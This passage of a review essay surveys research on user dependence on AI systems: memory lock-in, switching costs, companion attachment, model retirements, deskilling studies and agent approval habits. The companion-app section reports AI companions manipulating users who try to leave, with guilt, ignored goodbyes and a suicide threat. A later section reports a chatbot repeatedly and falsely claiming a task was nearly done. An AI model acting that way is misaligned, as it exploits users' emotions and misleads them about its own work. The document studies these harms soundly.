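- **Narrative control.** Whoever holds the archive can say what happened. If Ruth disputes a charge, the provider can cite transcripts, while she has only her recollection.
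- **Dependence asymmetry.** Ruth stops keeping notes of what she agreed with suppliers because the system can look it up. The system still works without her memory, but she can't do her job without its memory.
- **Vulnerability accumulation.** Over time, the record shows where she is easiest to influence, such as her money worries or the evenings when she feels lonely.

Dependence asymmetry makes the other three more serious, because a user who can't afford to leave has to put up with them.

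The same paper offers six design principles:

1. Memory should serve the user's goals. The system could ask whether to keep an episode, and let her arrange what it keeps around her own projects.
2. Users should be able to see what the system has stored, learn why it brought something up, and challenge or delete it.
3. Systems should forget. Old records could expire or count for less, and the system could ask again before making a risky use of old information.
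4. Memory should support the user's own. Showing Ruth the dates and reasons behind a past decision does this better than telling her what she always chooses.
5. Information should stay in its context, so that what she says about her health doesn't affect an offer of credit.
6. Outside bodies should set limits on retention, enforce rights to move and erase data, and audit companies.

These principles can conflict. If the provider deletes Ruth's conversations after six months, it has less power over her, but unless she has kept a copy, she also loses the record she would need to dispute last year's charge.

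In this conceptual paper, Dorri and Zwick report no experiment but state propositions for other researchers to test. One is that letting the system remember more improves users' well-being up to a point and then reduces it. Another is that a right to take one's history elsewhere weakens lock-in. One experiment they suggest would compare an assistant that keeps conversations for 30 days with one that keeps them for two years.

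### What Ruth would lose by changing provider

Suppose Ruth pays $20 a month for an AI assistant, and an equally good rival charges the same. She expects to spend 15 hours teaching the rival about her clients, templates and preferences. At $50 an hour, switching would cost her $750, or $31.25 a month over the two more years she plans to use an assistant. This amount is a measure of her present provider's power over her, because the provider could raise its price by almost that much before she would save money by leaving.

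If Ruth could export her history in a form the rival assistant could read, she might spend three hours teaching the new assistant instead of 15. Switching would then cost her $150, or $6.25 a month over two years, and her current provider could raise its price only one-fifth as much before leaving became cheaper than staying.

She can export her conversations, her page of standing instructions, and the facts the system has saved about her, but not the old model's manner, such as how it interprets a hurried request. She would also lose some of her own skill, because part of what she learned in a year was how to phrase things for that model.

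A user who carries her profile to a new system could bring along the problem she wanted to escape. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a short profile of the user made three of five models more likely to take the user's side in a personal conflict.

Deleting conversations reduces the provider's advantage over Ruth but doesn't make it easier for her to leave. If she deletes a conversation, the system may no longer be able to bring it up, but the provider may still have copies of it or conclusions the system drew from it. If the provider trained a model on the conversation, erasing the text doesn't change the model, which is why Dorri and Zwick treat a duty to make models "unlearn" as separate from a duty to delete. Ruth would also need to export her history before deleting it to avoid losing it herself.

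Some users of AI companions have lost chats they wanted to keep, and others have worried that a company kept data they didn't want it to have. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classed as probably written by teenagers. One user believed they had only hidden a conversation, then found most of their older chats missing. Another worried that the company still kept data after they had turned the history off. Some copied old conversations into a new account to carry on with the same characters. One thought they could rebuild a character on another service, but that it wouldn't feel like the same companion.

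These accounts show what can go wrong, but not how often, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse. They also had no way to verify anyone's age. Still, the accounts suggest that portability helps some users much more than others. Ruth's templates are nearly as useful in a new system as in the old one, whereas someone who misses a particular companion may get little from a file of its messages.

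### Four weeks of daily conversation

Emotional attachment makes it harder to leave an AI system, even when users can export their data. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI tested how this attachment develops. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

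The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic. Participants used text, a neutral professional voice or a more expressive voice. They either chose their own topics, answered a set personal question each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or discussed a set impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology.

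Most people were barely attached to the chatbot after the first week. Their emotional dependence, defined here as distress when separated from the chatbot and a need for it, averaged 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5. By the end, those who spent more time with the chatbot each day were more dependent on it, lonelier, and less sociable with other people, even after adjusting for their starting levels.

This result doesn't show that heavy use causes dependence, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Someone who was growing attached or having a lonely month would probably have talked longer.

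The randomised comparisons are better evidence about causes. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those using either voice were slightly less dependent than those using text, and those given personal questions were less dependent, though a little lonelier, than those who chose their own topics. These results don't fit the expectation that a human-like voice and intimate topics create the strongest bond. The advantages of voice faded among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Among these heavier users, those with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than those using text.

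Participants spent 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.35 with text. If an expressive voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them dependent, then comparing people who spent equal time leaves out one way voice could do harm.

Across all conditions, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly during the month. Fang and colleagues did not include a group without a chatbot, and they note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who had already used companion apps ended the study more dependent than others, which may mean they brought old habits with them.

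### Wanting a system more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to continue or repeat it). The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel compelled to play long after it stops being fun. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether AI companionship can separate liking from wanting.

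They varied how "relationship-seeking" a chatbot was, meaning how much it used humour, displayed emotion, claimed to have had human experiences, disclosed things about itself and expressed interest in the user. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, called a steering vector, that corresponded to this behaviour. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model more formal. They could set the dose anywhere from −1 for the coldest version, through 0 for the unmodified model, to +1 for the warmest. Participants couldn't easily undo the dose by telling the chatbot to behave differently.

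In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional or political topics and whether the chatbot could access their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

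| What participants reported | Average difference | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) | Stable |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.04 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
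| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | Compared only before and after the month |

Liking and wanting diverged modestly. Participants enjoyed the warmer versions less as the weeks passed but became sadder when conversations ended. They never came to dislike these versions, though, and still found them more engaging than the others in the last session. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. This fits growing attachment, but people may also feel a little sad at the end of any pleasant routine.

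A behavioural measure gave weaker support. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly overall, although a moderately warm version received the most goodbyes.

Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by how each person's ratings of wanting and liking the chatbot changed. Both ratings rose for 45.2 percent of participants and fell for 18.1 percent. Another 13.8 percent liked the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23.0 percent wanted it more while liking it less. The researchers see this last pattern as a sign that dependency may be forming.

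Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person shows the pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Together with their reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25 percent of people show the pattern with the relationship-seeking version and about 21 percent with the relationship-avoiding one. Most people with the pattern would therefore have shown it with a relationship-avoiding chatbot too, perhaps because small random changes in someone's ratings can be enough to put them in this group. So the 23 percent is not the share of people whom relationship-seeking chatbots made dependent. The effect was larger when a relationship-seeking version was combined with emotional topics, at one additional person for every 11.

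Liking and attachment both peaked at a dose of warmth of about 0.5, and participants reacted less favourably to the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They found that the median 2025 model behaved like one with a dose of 0.28, which is more than halfway to the level that produced the strongest attachment.

The trial gives limited support to Dorri and Zwick's emphasis on memory. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot could use their earlier conversations, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 when it couldn't. But access to the history had no significant effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their well-being, and made them see it as only slightly more of a friend. People could also mistake warmth for memory, since they thought the relationship-seeking versions knew them better even when those versions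 had no access to earlier chats. The trial didn't test how hard it is to leave, because nobody switched, and participants had only a month of short conversations to lose, much less than Ruth's year of business records.

Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot produced no detectable change in emotional or social health. Participants who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had used the chatbot only once. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. The comparison with one-time users is tentative because the researchers could not randomise who had one conversation and who had a month of them.

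The two trials' findings on conversation topics seem to conflict. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, emotional conversations increased reliance by 8.61 points compared with debates about British policy. In Fang and colleagues' trial, personal questions reduced emotional dependence compared with conversations on any topic the participant liked. The different comparison groups may explain the conflict. A free conversation may create more attachment than a set personal question, which may create more than a policy debate.

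### Companions that discourage leaving

Both trials used chatbots under the researchers' control. Commercial companions may also respond to a user's attempt to leave in ways that make leaving harder. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun romantic relationships with AI systems between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories.

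Many of the companions ended each message with another question. When one man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked why it was concerned. A woman who planned to delete the app Replika after her exams doubted her decision because of its farewell. In the most extreme case, a user tried to break up with a companion that had become possessive, and it told her it would kill itself if she left. She left, and was afraid to try another AI relationship.

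Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning designs that benefit the product at the user's expense by exploiting people's urge to care for a relationship. The chat histories are good evidence of what users faced, but weaker evidence of why. A user created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character who had a mental illness. A model playing that role might produce such a threat even if no one at the company wanted it. The provider would still be responsible for allowing it, but the remedy could be to limit what any character may say rather than to change a deliberate strategy for keeping customers.

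The interviews also can't show how common these replies are, because the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) avoids this problem by sending farewells to companion apps directly. A language model played the user, chatted briefly with a companion, and then said goodbye with a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Six apps each gave 200 replies, and two people sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies hinted that the user would miss something, some implied that leaving would hurt the companion, some pressed the user with questions, and some ignored the goodbye. Since software played the user, this part of the research shows what the apps send when someone tries to leave, but not whether a person would have stayed.

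Responsibility is clearer when the message is part of the app itself. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a summary of University of British Columbia research, describes an automatic pop-up that Character.AI showed to users who tried to delete their accounts. It used both attachment and memory as reasons to stay, warning users that they would lose "the love we shared…and the memories we have together".

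Other features create a sense of duty before the user thinks of leaving. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, gives as examples companions that unlock new abilities with frequent use and those that seem to need a daily visit. People can feel this duty even when they know the companion is software. In one of the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, a user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot wasn't real.

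### When the provider changes or retires a companion

A provider can also end the relationship. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which was known for its warm and flattering style. Users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. In the same notice, dated 29 January, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' warning.

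*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27 percent expressed an emotional bond, such as companionship, and 6.3 percent expressed both a bond and a practical need for it. Many complaints were therefore not about love or friendship. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, including one who called it a partner in a creative business. Others objected mainly to having no say, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

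The August protest was a coalition of weaker parties, one of Emerson's four ways to restore balance. It kept GPT-4o available for about six more months but did not change who controlled the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI justified the final retirement by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and it leaves out those who would have chosen the model but couldn't, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

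Users who moved to a newer model could soon have to move again. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March, within four weeks of withdrawing GPT-4o.

At first, software developers could still connect their own programs to GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were making their own replacements. Technical skill thus made some people less dependent on ChatGPT, but anyone whose program used OpenAI's model still depended on OpenAI.

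A provider can have good reasons to retire a model. Old models cost money to run, and one that flatters its users may distort their beliefs. If users had a permanent right to keep a model, the provider would have to preserve the model's faults too. The power Lange calls constitutive control lets a company repair a companion as well as remove it. Users can accept that a company should have this power and still reasonably object to how it is used, for example when the company gives them only two weeks' notice.

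Namvarpour and colleagues collected descriptions of how such changes feel from users who seem to be teenagers. One said the character was dead after a model update, although the user's account and its history may have remained. Another described an update as an unwanted breakup. An adult interviewed by Pang and colleagues had feared for a time that she would lose her companion to "the edicts of the platform".

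Attachment also lets a provider charge more. One of the Reddit users kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. In Ruth's case, the provider could charge up to $31.25 more a month before she would save money by leaving. But for someone who believes that no other service can supply the same companion, the only limit on the price is what that person can afford.

### Whether attachment to AI is addiction

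The UBC researchers argue that some people are addicted to chatbots. They analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted or worried that they were, and looked for six components of behavioural addiction, including relapse and conflict with the rest of life. They found users who couldn't stop thinking about a chatbot, who became anxious when they tried to quit, and whose work or relationships suffered. One user repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app.

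Posts like these are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop. They can't show how many people feel this way, and users who already suspect they are addicted will report more apparent symptoms of addiction than ordinary users. The posts also can't show whether the chatbot caused the distress or whether people turned to it because they were already distressed.

Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, go further, proposing that chatbot use can fit a behavioural-addiction framework and may interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Their viewpoint article draws on early clinical observations, so the proposal is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

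*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes competing definitions of problematic AI use, which has no official clinical diagnosis. Some of the studies it covers define addiction by excessive attachment and difficulty stopping, while others look at feeling "incomplete" without access to AI.

According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers have either adapted questionnaires for social media, smartphone or internet addiction or written their own. Scales of symptoms such as craving and withdrawal can confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. If the system failed the day before a tax deadline, Ruth would feel anxious, want it back urgently and find that her work suffered. She could score highly on such a scale without being emotionally attached to the system.

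*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviewed 51 publications on trust, attachment, problematic use and dependence. Only 22 reported new empirical evidence, and Yan judged the support they provided to be relatively weak in 16 cases and moderate in six. Yan worked alone and did not keep complete search records, so another reviewer might have chosen or graded the studies differently. But the criticism that labels such as reliance, attachment and dependence refer to different processes doesn't depend on the exact count.

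This criticism weakens any claim that a known share of chatbot users is addicted, as well as conclusions from surveys taken at one moment. For example, a survey of 123 Replika users found that people who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The relationship may have caused the dependence, or dependent users may have rated it more highly. In either case, what is measured as withdrawal may be ordinary sadness.

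Kirk and colleagues' main finding still holds, because it rests on random assignment and doesn't depend on anyone being addicted. A warmer chatbot made people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship later. The effects were modest, and the trial lasted a month. The researchers note that, unlike in severe addiction, the highest level of warmth put people off instead of making them more dependent, and the average participant showed no measurable harm. They think the pattern is better described as displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces something more beneficial.

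The evidence also supports the claim that losing an AI companion can cause real distress, although nobody knows how often it does. The provider's power to alter or retire a model is well documented. Dorri and Zwick's claim that accumulated memory locks users in is plausible but has not been tested directly.

A user who isn't ill can still find it hard to leave, though whether she is addicted affects what help she needs. Some people in the UBC researchers' sample managed to cut down. Writing, drawing, gaming and other hobbies helped some of them, and for those who had become emotionally attached, building relationships with other people helped the most.

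## How users lose or keep the ability to manage without the system

Even if Ruth could take her records to an equally good rival and felt no attachment to the old system, she might still be unable to manage without AI. In month one, her own skill was one of her alternatives to the system, but it declines if she doesn't use it.

When the system takes over a user's monthly reconciliations, she gets less practice at them. She becomes slower and less sure of herself, so she is more inclined to hand over the next task too. She asks the system questions she used to ask her colleague, and no longer hears what the colleague would have mentioned in passing. She also gets worse at checking the work, because checking takes the same knowledge as doing it. After a year without reconciling an account by hand, she is less likely to notice a payment entered in the wrong month.

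Suppose the system makes 10 errors in every 1,000 entries. In month one Ruth catches 8 of them, so 2 get through. By month twelve she catches only 4, so 6 get through. If a new model then halves the errors to 5 and she still catches 40 percent, 3 get through, which is still more than in month one. If the new model makes only 2 errors, about 1 gets through, which is fewer than in month one. Whether her lost skill matters therefore depends partly on how fast the system improves.

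### Which losses matter

People can often do without the skills they lose by relying on AI systems. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially, while getting better at designing software and directing AI agents.

Losing a skill is mostly harmless if the user can still tell whether the work is right and get it done some other way. Ruth can safely forget how to write a spreadsheet formula, because she can look it up and would still notice an absurd total. But if she forgets what a supplier's account should look like at the end of the month, she can't check this system's work or a competing one's.

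A user can also lose only one of these abilities. Ruth might still recognise a bad tax answer but be too slow to finish the returns herself before the deadline. Or she might be able to hire an accountant tomorrow but unable to judge whether the accountant is better than the system.

### Learning a programming library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people who work with AI's help still learn the skills needed to check that work. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could consult a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

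Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested the abilities a person needs to supervise code written by AI: finding faults in code, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas. They left out writing code because a programmer can easily fix a syntax mistake with a web search.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (d = 0.74), or about 15 percent of the marks, although the paper reports the gap as 17 percent and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50 and 67 percent. The gap was largest on finding faults. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. However, everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four people in the other group did not.

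Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39 percent |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35 percent |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24 percent |
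| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65 percent |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68 percent |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86 percent |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers. Only access to the assistant was randomly assigned, so the experiment can show only the overall effect of having it. Still, the table suggests that people can use AI heavily and learn a good deal if they also try to understand what it produces.

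The experiment tested how people learn a new skill, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers lose old ones. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later. They were also told to finish as fast as possible, which may have encouraged them to hand over work they would otherwise have tried to understand. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which require less thought from the user, to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, but they did not test any agents.

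### Detecting growths after routine AI use

Studying doctors who already have a skill is a better way to test whether people lose it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to adenoma detection without AI at four Polish centres after they introduced such a tool.

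Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). After it arrived, the tool was on for some days and off for others. In the first three months, the detection rate in examinations done with the tool off was 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5.

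The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the total number of examinations also rose between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload, rather than AI, could have lowered detection. Chance may also have contributed. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 percent, had the largest fall, and unusually high rates tend to be lower when measured again.

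The result is harder to interpret because, even with the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, below the original 28.4 percent, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. If only unaided skill had declined, the tool should have made up for at least some of the loss, and perhaps all of it. A change in patients or workload would lower both rates, but so would a loss of skill that the tool only partly offset. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

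Three months is also a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less focused and less motivated when the tool was off. If so, they had lost the habit of paying close attention more than the ability to recognise adenomas, and the habit might return if the tool were permanently removed.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested this more directly by following 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. It covered 5,013 examinations and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

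| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may disappear once the tool is permanently removed. A doctor who expects the tool back the next day may look less carefully than one who knows it won't return.

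The trial does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to 0.76 times the original odds of detection. From a starting rate of 28.3 percent, that would be a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. By the last period, the less experienced doctors had been in the trial for an average of nearly two years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in that period.

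Other results are evidence against deskilling. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors in which those who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve without AI, while the weaker ones did not change significantly. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of experience could explain the improvement, whatever the effect of AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but their study was retrospective and compared only six doctors.

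Trainees can learn where to look from a tool that marks a spot, but learners can skip the exercise if an assistant writes the whole program for them. This could explain why AI seemed to help Orzeszko and colleagues' trainees but hindered Shen and Tamkin's programmers, although the studies differ in too many other ways to show that it does.

Recent reviews are cautious about deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of it among clinicians only in the Polish study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the colonoscopy evidence inconsistent. The Polish result is a good reason to test doctors without AI from time to time, but it is weak evidence that AI makes experts permanently worse.

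### Two weeks without AI assistants

Users may also stop asking other people for help. Most of the junior software developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) turned to AI first for technical questions they would once have put to documentation, online forums or experienced colleagues, and they said that learning through AI was shallower. In 12 of 13 accounts, the developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something. They still asked them about project conventions, business rules and the overall design.

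*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people who already rely on AI have to stop using it. The researchers randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. About 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so few of them used it mainly for company.

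Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. That would move someone of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to the 46th. They also reported more frequent in-person interactions (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (0.10). The gap between the two groups in how many people they dealt with each day widened over the two weeks. The break had no detectable effect on time spent working and no significant effect on emotional state or broader measures of well-being.

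When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 41.5 percent of the answers described an improvement and 42.3 percent little or no change. In 7.7 percent, participants said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as by asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues. Within two weeks, these users had returned to alternatives they had stopped using.

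Two weeks after the experiment ended, with participants free to use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more autonomous (0.18 each), although neither difference had been significant at the end of the break. The follow-up did not cover in-person contact, so nobody knows whether that effect lasted. Participants in the two-week group said they were using AI less than the others, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between groups.

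Participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break to do them good. The groups also had different dropout rates. About 14 percent of the two-week group did not complete the final survey, compared with 26 percent of the one-day group, who had far less money at stake. Correcting for this difference gave similar results. About a fifth of those who stayed in the two-week group broke the ban at least once, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller than that of a complete break.

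The experiment also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone in Ruth's position might refuse, because $40 would be far too little to make up for losing the system just before a tax deadline, so the experiment may leave out the most dependent users.

The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account longer, but it did not vary with how much time they spent using AI each day. This fits a gradual change in whom people ask for help, though early adopters may already have differed from later ones.

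### Users who feel more capable

Many regular users would disagree that AI has made them less able to manage without it. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants recorded video diaries, and the researchers then interviewed each of them for about two hours in their homes and offices, often going through recent AI conversations with them. The researchers interviewed twelve of them again.

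Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, meaning an ability to take meaningful action and shape their own lives. Some said they finished tasks faster or thought more clearly, and others said they handled emotions or relationships better. Fewer felt better able to deal with large institutions, but one father who had known nothing about autism services for his son said he could now test whether the clinicians he depended on were "worth their expertise". His account does not fit the view that AI simply makes people passive.

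Some of these gains would outlast the system. One woman credited AI with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and she would still be out if she lost access to the chatbot. Another user attributed a higher salary to the emails and meetings that AI helped her prepare. She might need the system to keep performing at that level, but she would keep the money she has already earned. A test of unaided skill would not measure either benefit.

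The same people often worried about losing ability. One American who used AI for data analysis was about to ask it for a simple sum when he told himself, "You're getting dumb." A woman who had lost a parent and felt estranged from family and friends said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". She reported some of the largest gains in the study, but AI had also replaced a friend who once gave her similar support. People with less stable lives tended to report larger gains, perhaps because they had fewer other sources of help.

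Users also put up with serious failures. The woman who had left the cult asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it told her several times that it was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she thought its benefits outweighed the failure.

The study shows what committed users value, but not how common these gains are or whether AI caused them. The researchers recruited daily users, so the sample left out people who had tried AI and given up. Google funded the work and employed several of the researchers. Beacock and colleagues warn that some gains may be illusory, or may come with a decline in what people can do later.

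### How felt and tested ability can diverge

A user judges her own ability mostly by what she achieves with the system, because that is how she normally works. Suppose Ruth answered 7 of 10 tax questions correctly in month one. By month twelve she answers 9 of 10 with the system's help but would manage only 5 alone. She feels more capable, and she is when she uses the system. She has no occasion to discover how few she can answer alone until the system fails or she has to judge one of its answers.

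People can also underestimate themselves. If Ruth could still answer 7 questions alone but believed she could manage only 3, she might stay dependent on the system and accept a price rise she didn't need to accept.

Users are sometimes aware of what they are missing. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group scored lower on the quiz and also reported having learned less. In the deactivation experiment, participants felt more competent and autonomous after going without AI for two weeks. Neither these participants nor those in Beacock and colleagues' study took a test of ability, so no one can say whether those feelings were accurate.

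Providers' usage records can't settle this either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what anyone could do without the tool, while controlled experiments test that ability on far fewer people.

A better study would measure both kinds of ability in the same people for at least a year. It could recruit bookkeepers who don't yet use AI for reconciliations and assign them at random to work without it, to use it freely, or to use it but do one week in four by hand. Every three months, participants would rate how capable they felt and predict their own scores. They would then complete four supervised tasks:

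- reconcile an account alone;
- reconcile another with AI, to measure any real gain;
- find errors that the researchers had planted in an account reconciled by AI, to test whether they could still check its work;
- finish a job without their usual system but with anything else they liked, including a colleague or a rival product, to test whether they could leave.

If people felt more capable while their unaided scores fell, their confidence would be a poor guide to how well they would cope without AI. But if they still found the planted errors and finished the job by other means, the lower scores would be largely harmless. At the end of the year, everyone could work without AI for two weeks and retake the tests. A quick recovery would suggest lapsed habits, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect of the Polish doctors, while scores that stayed low would suggest lost skill.

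The study would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, which is less than half the effect Shen and Tamkin found. To allow for a fifth dropping out, it would have to recruit about 220 per group, or 660 in all. It would also have to supervise participants, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

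The hardest part may be finding bookkeepers willing to avoid AI for a year. Zhao and colleagues expect experiments on new users to get harder as the number of people who don't use AI shrinks. Researchers could instead start with people who already use it and randomly assign some to stop. This would show how much ability they regain, but measuring how much they had lost would also require test results from before they started using AI.

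## How users' supervision of AI agents changes with experience

Checking an agent's work takes attention as well as skill. Suppose Ruth's agent is chasing unpaid catering bills for one of her restaurants. She can answer an approval prompt, a request for permission, before each action the agent takes, such as opening a file or sending an email. Or she can watch it work and interrupt if it starts writing to the wrong customer. Approving each action can stop a mistake before it happens, but Ruth has to make a decision at every step. Watching requires far fewer decisions, but she has to notice a mistake in time, because she can't take back an email once it's sent.

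Most evidence on how people move between these two methods comes from programmers, the first to use agents on a large scale.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, a programming agent that edits files and runs commands. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent take every action without asking for permission, in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

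Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is stopped by the user.

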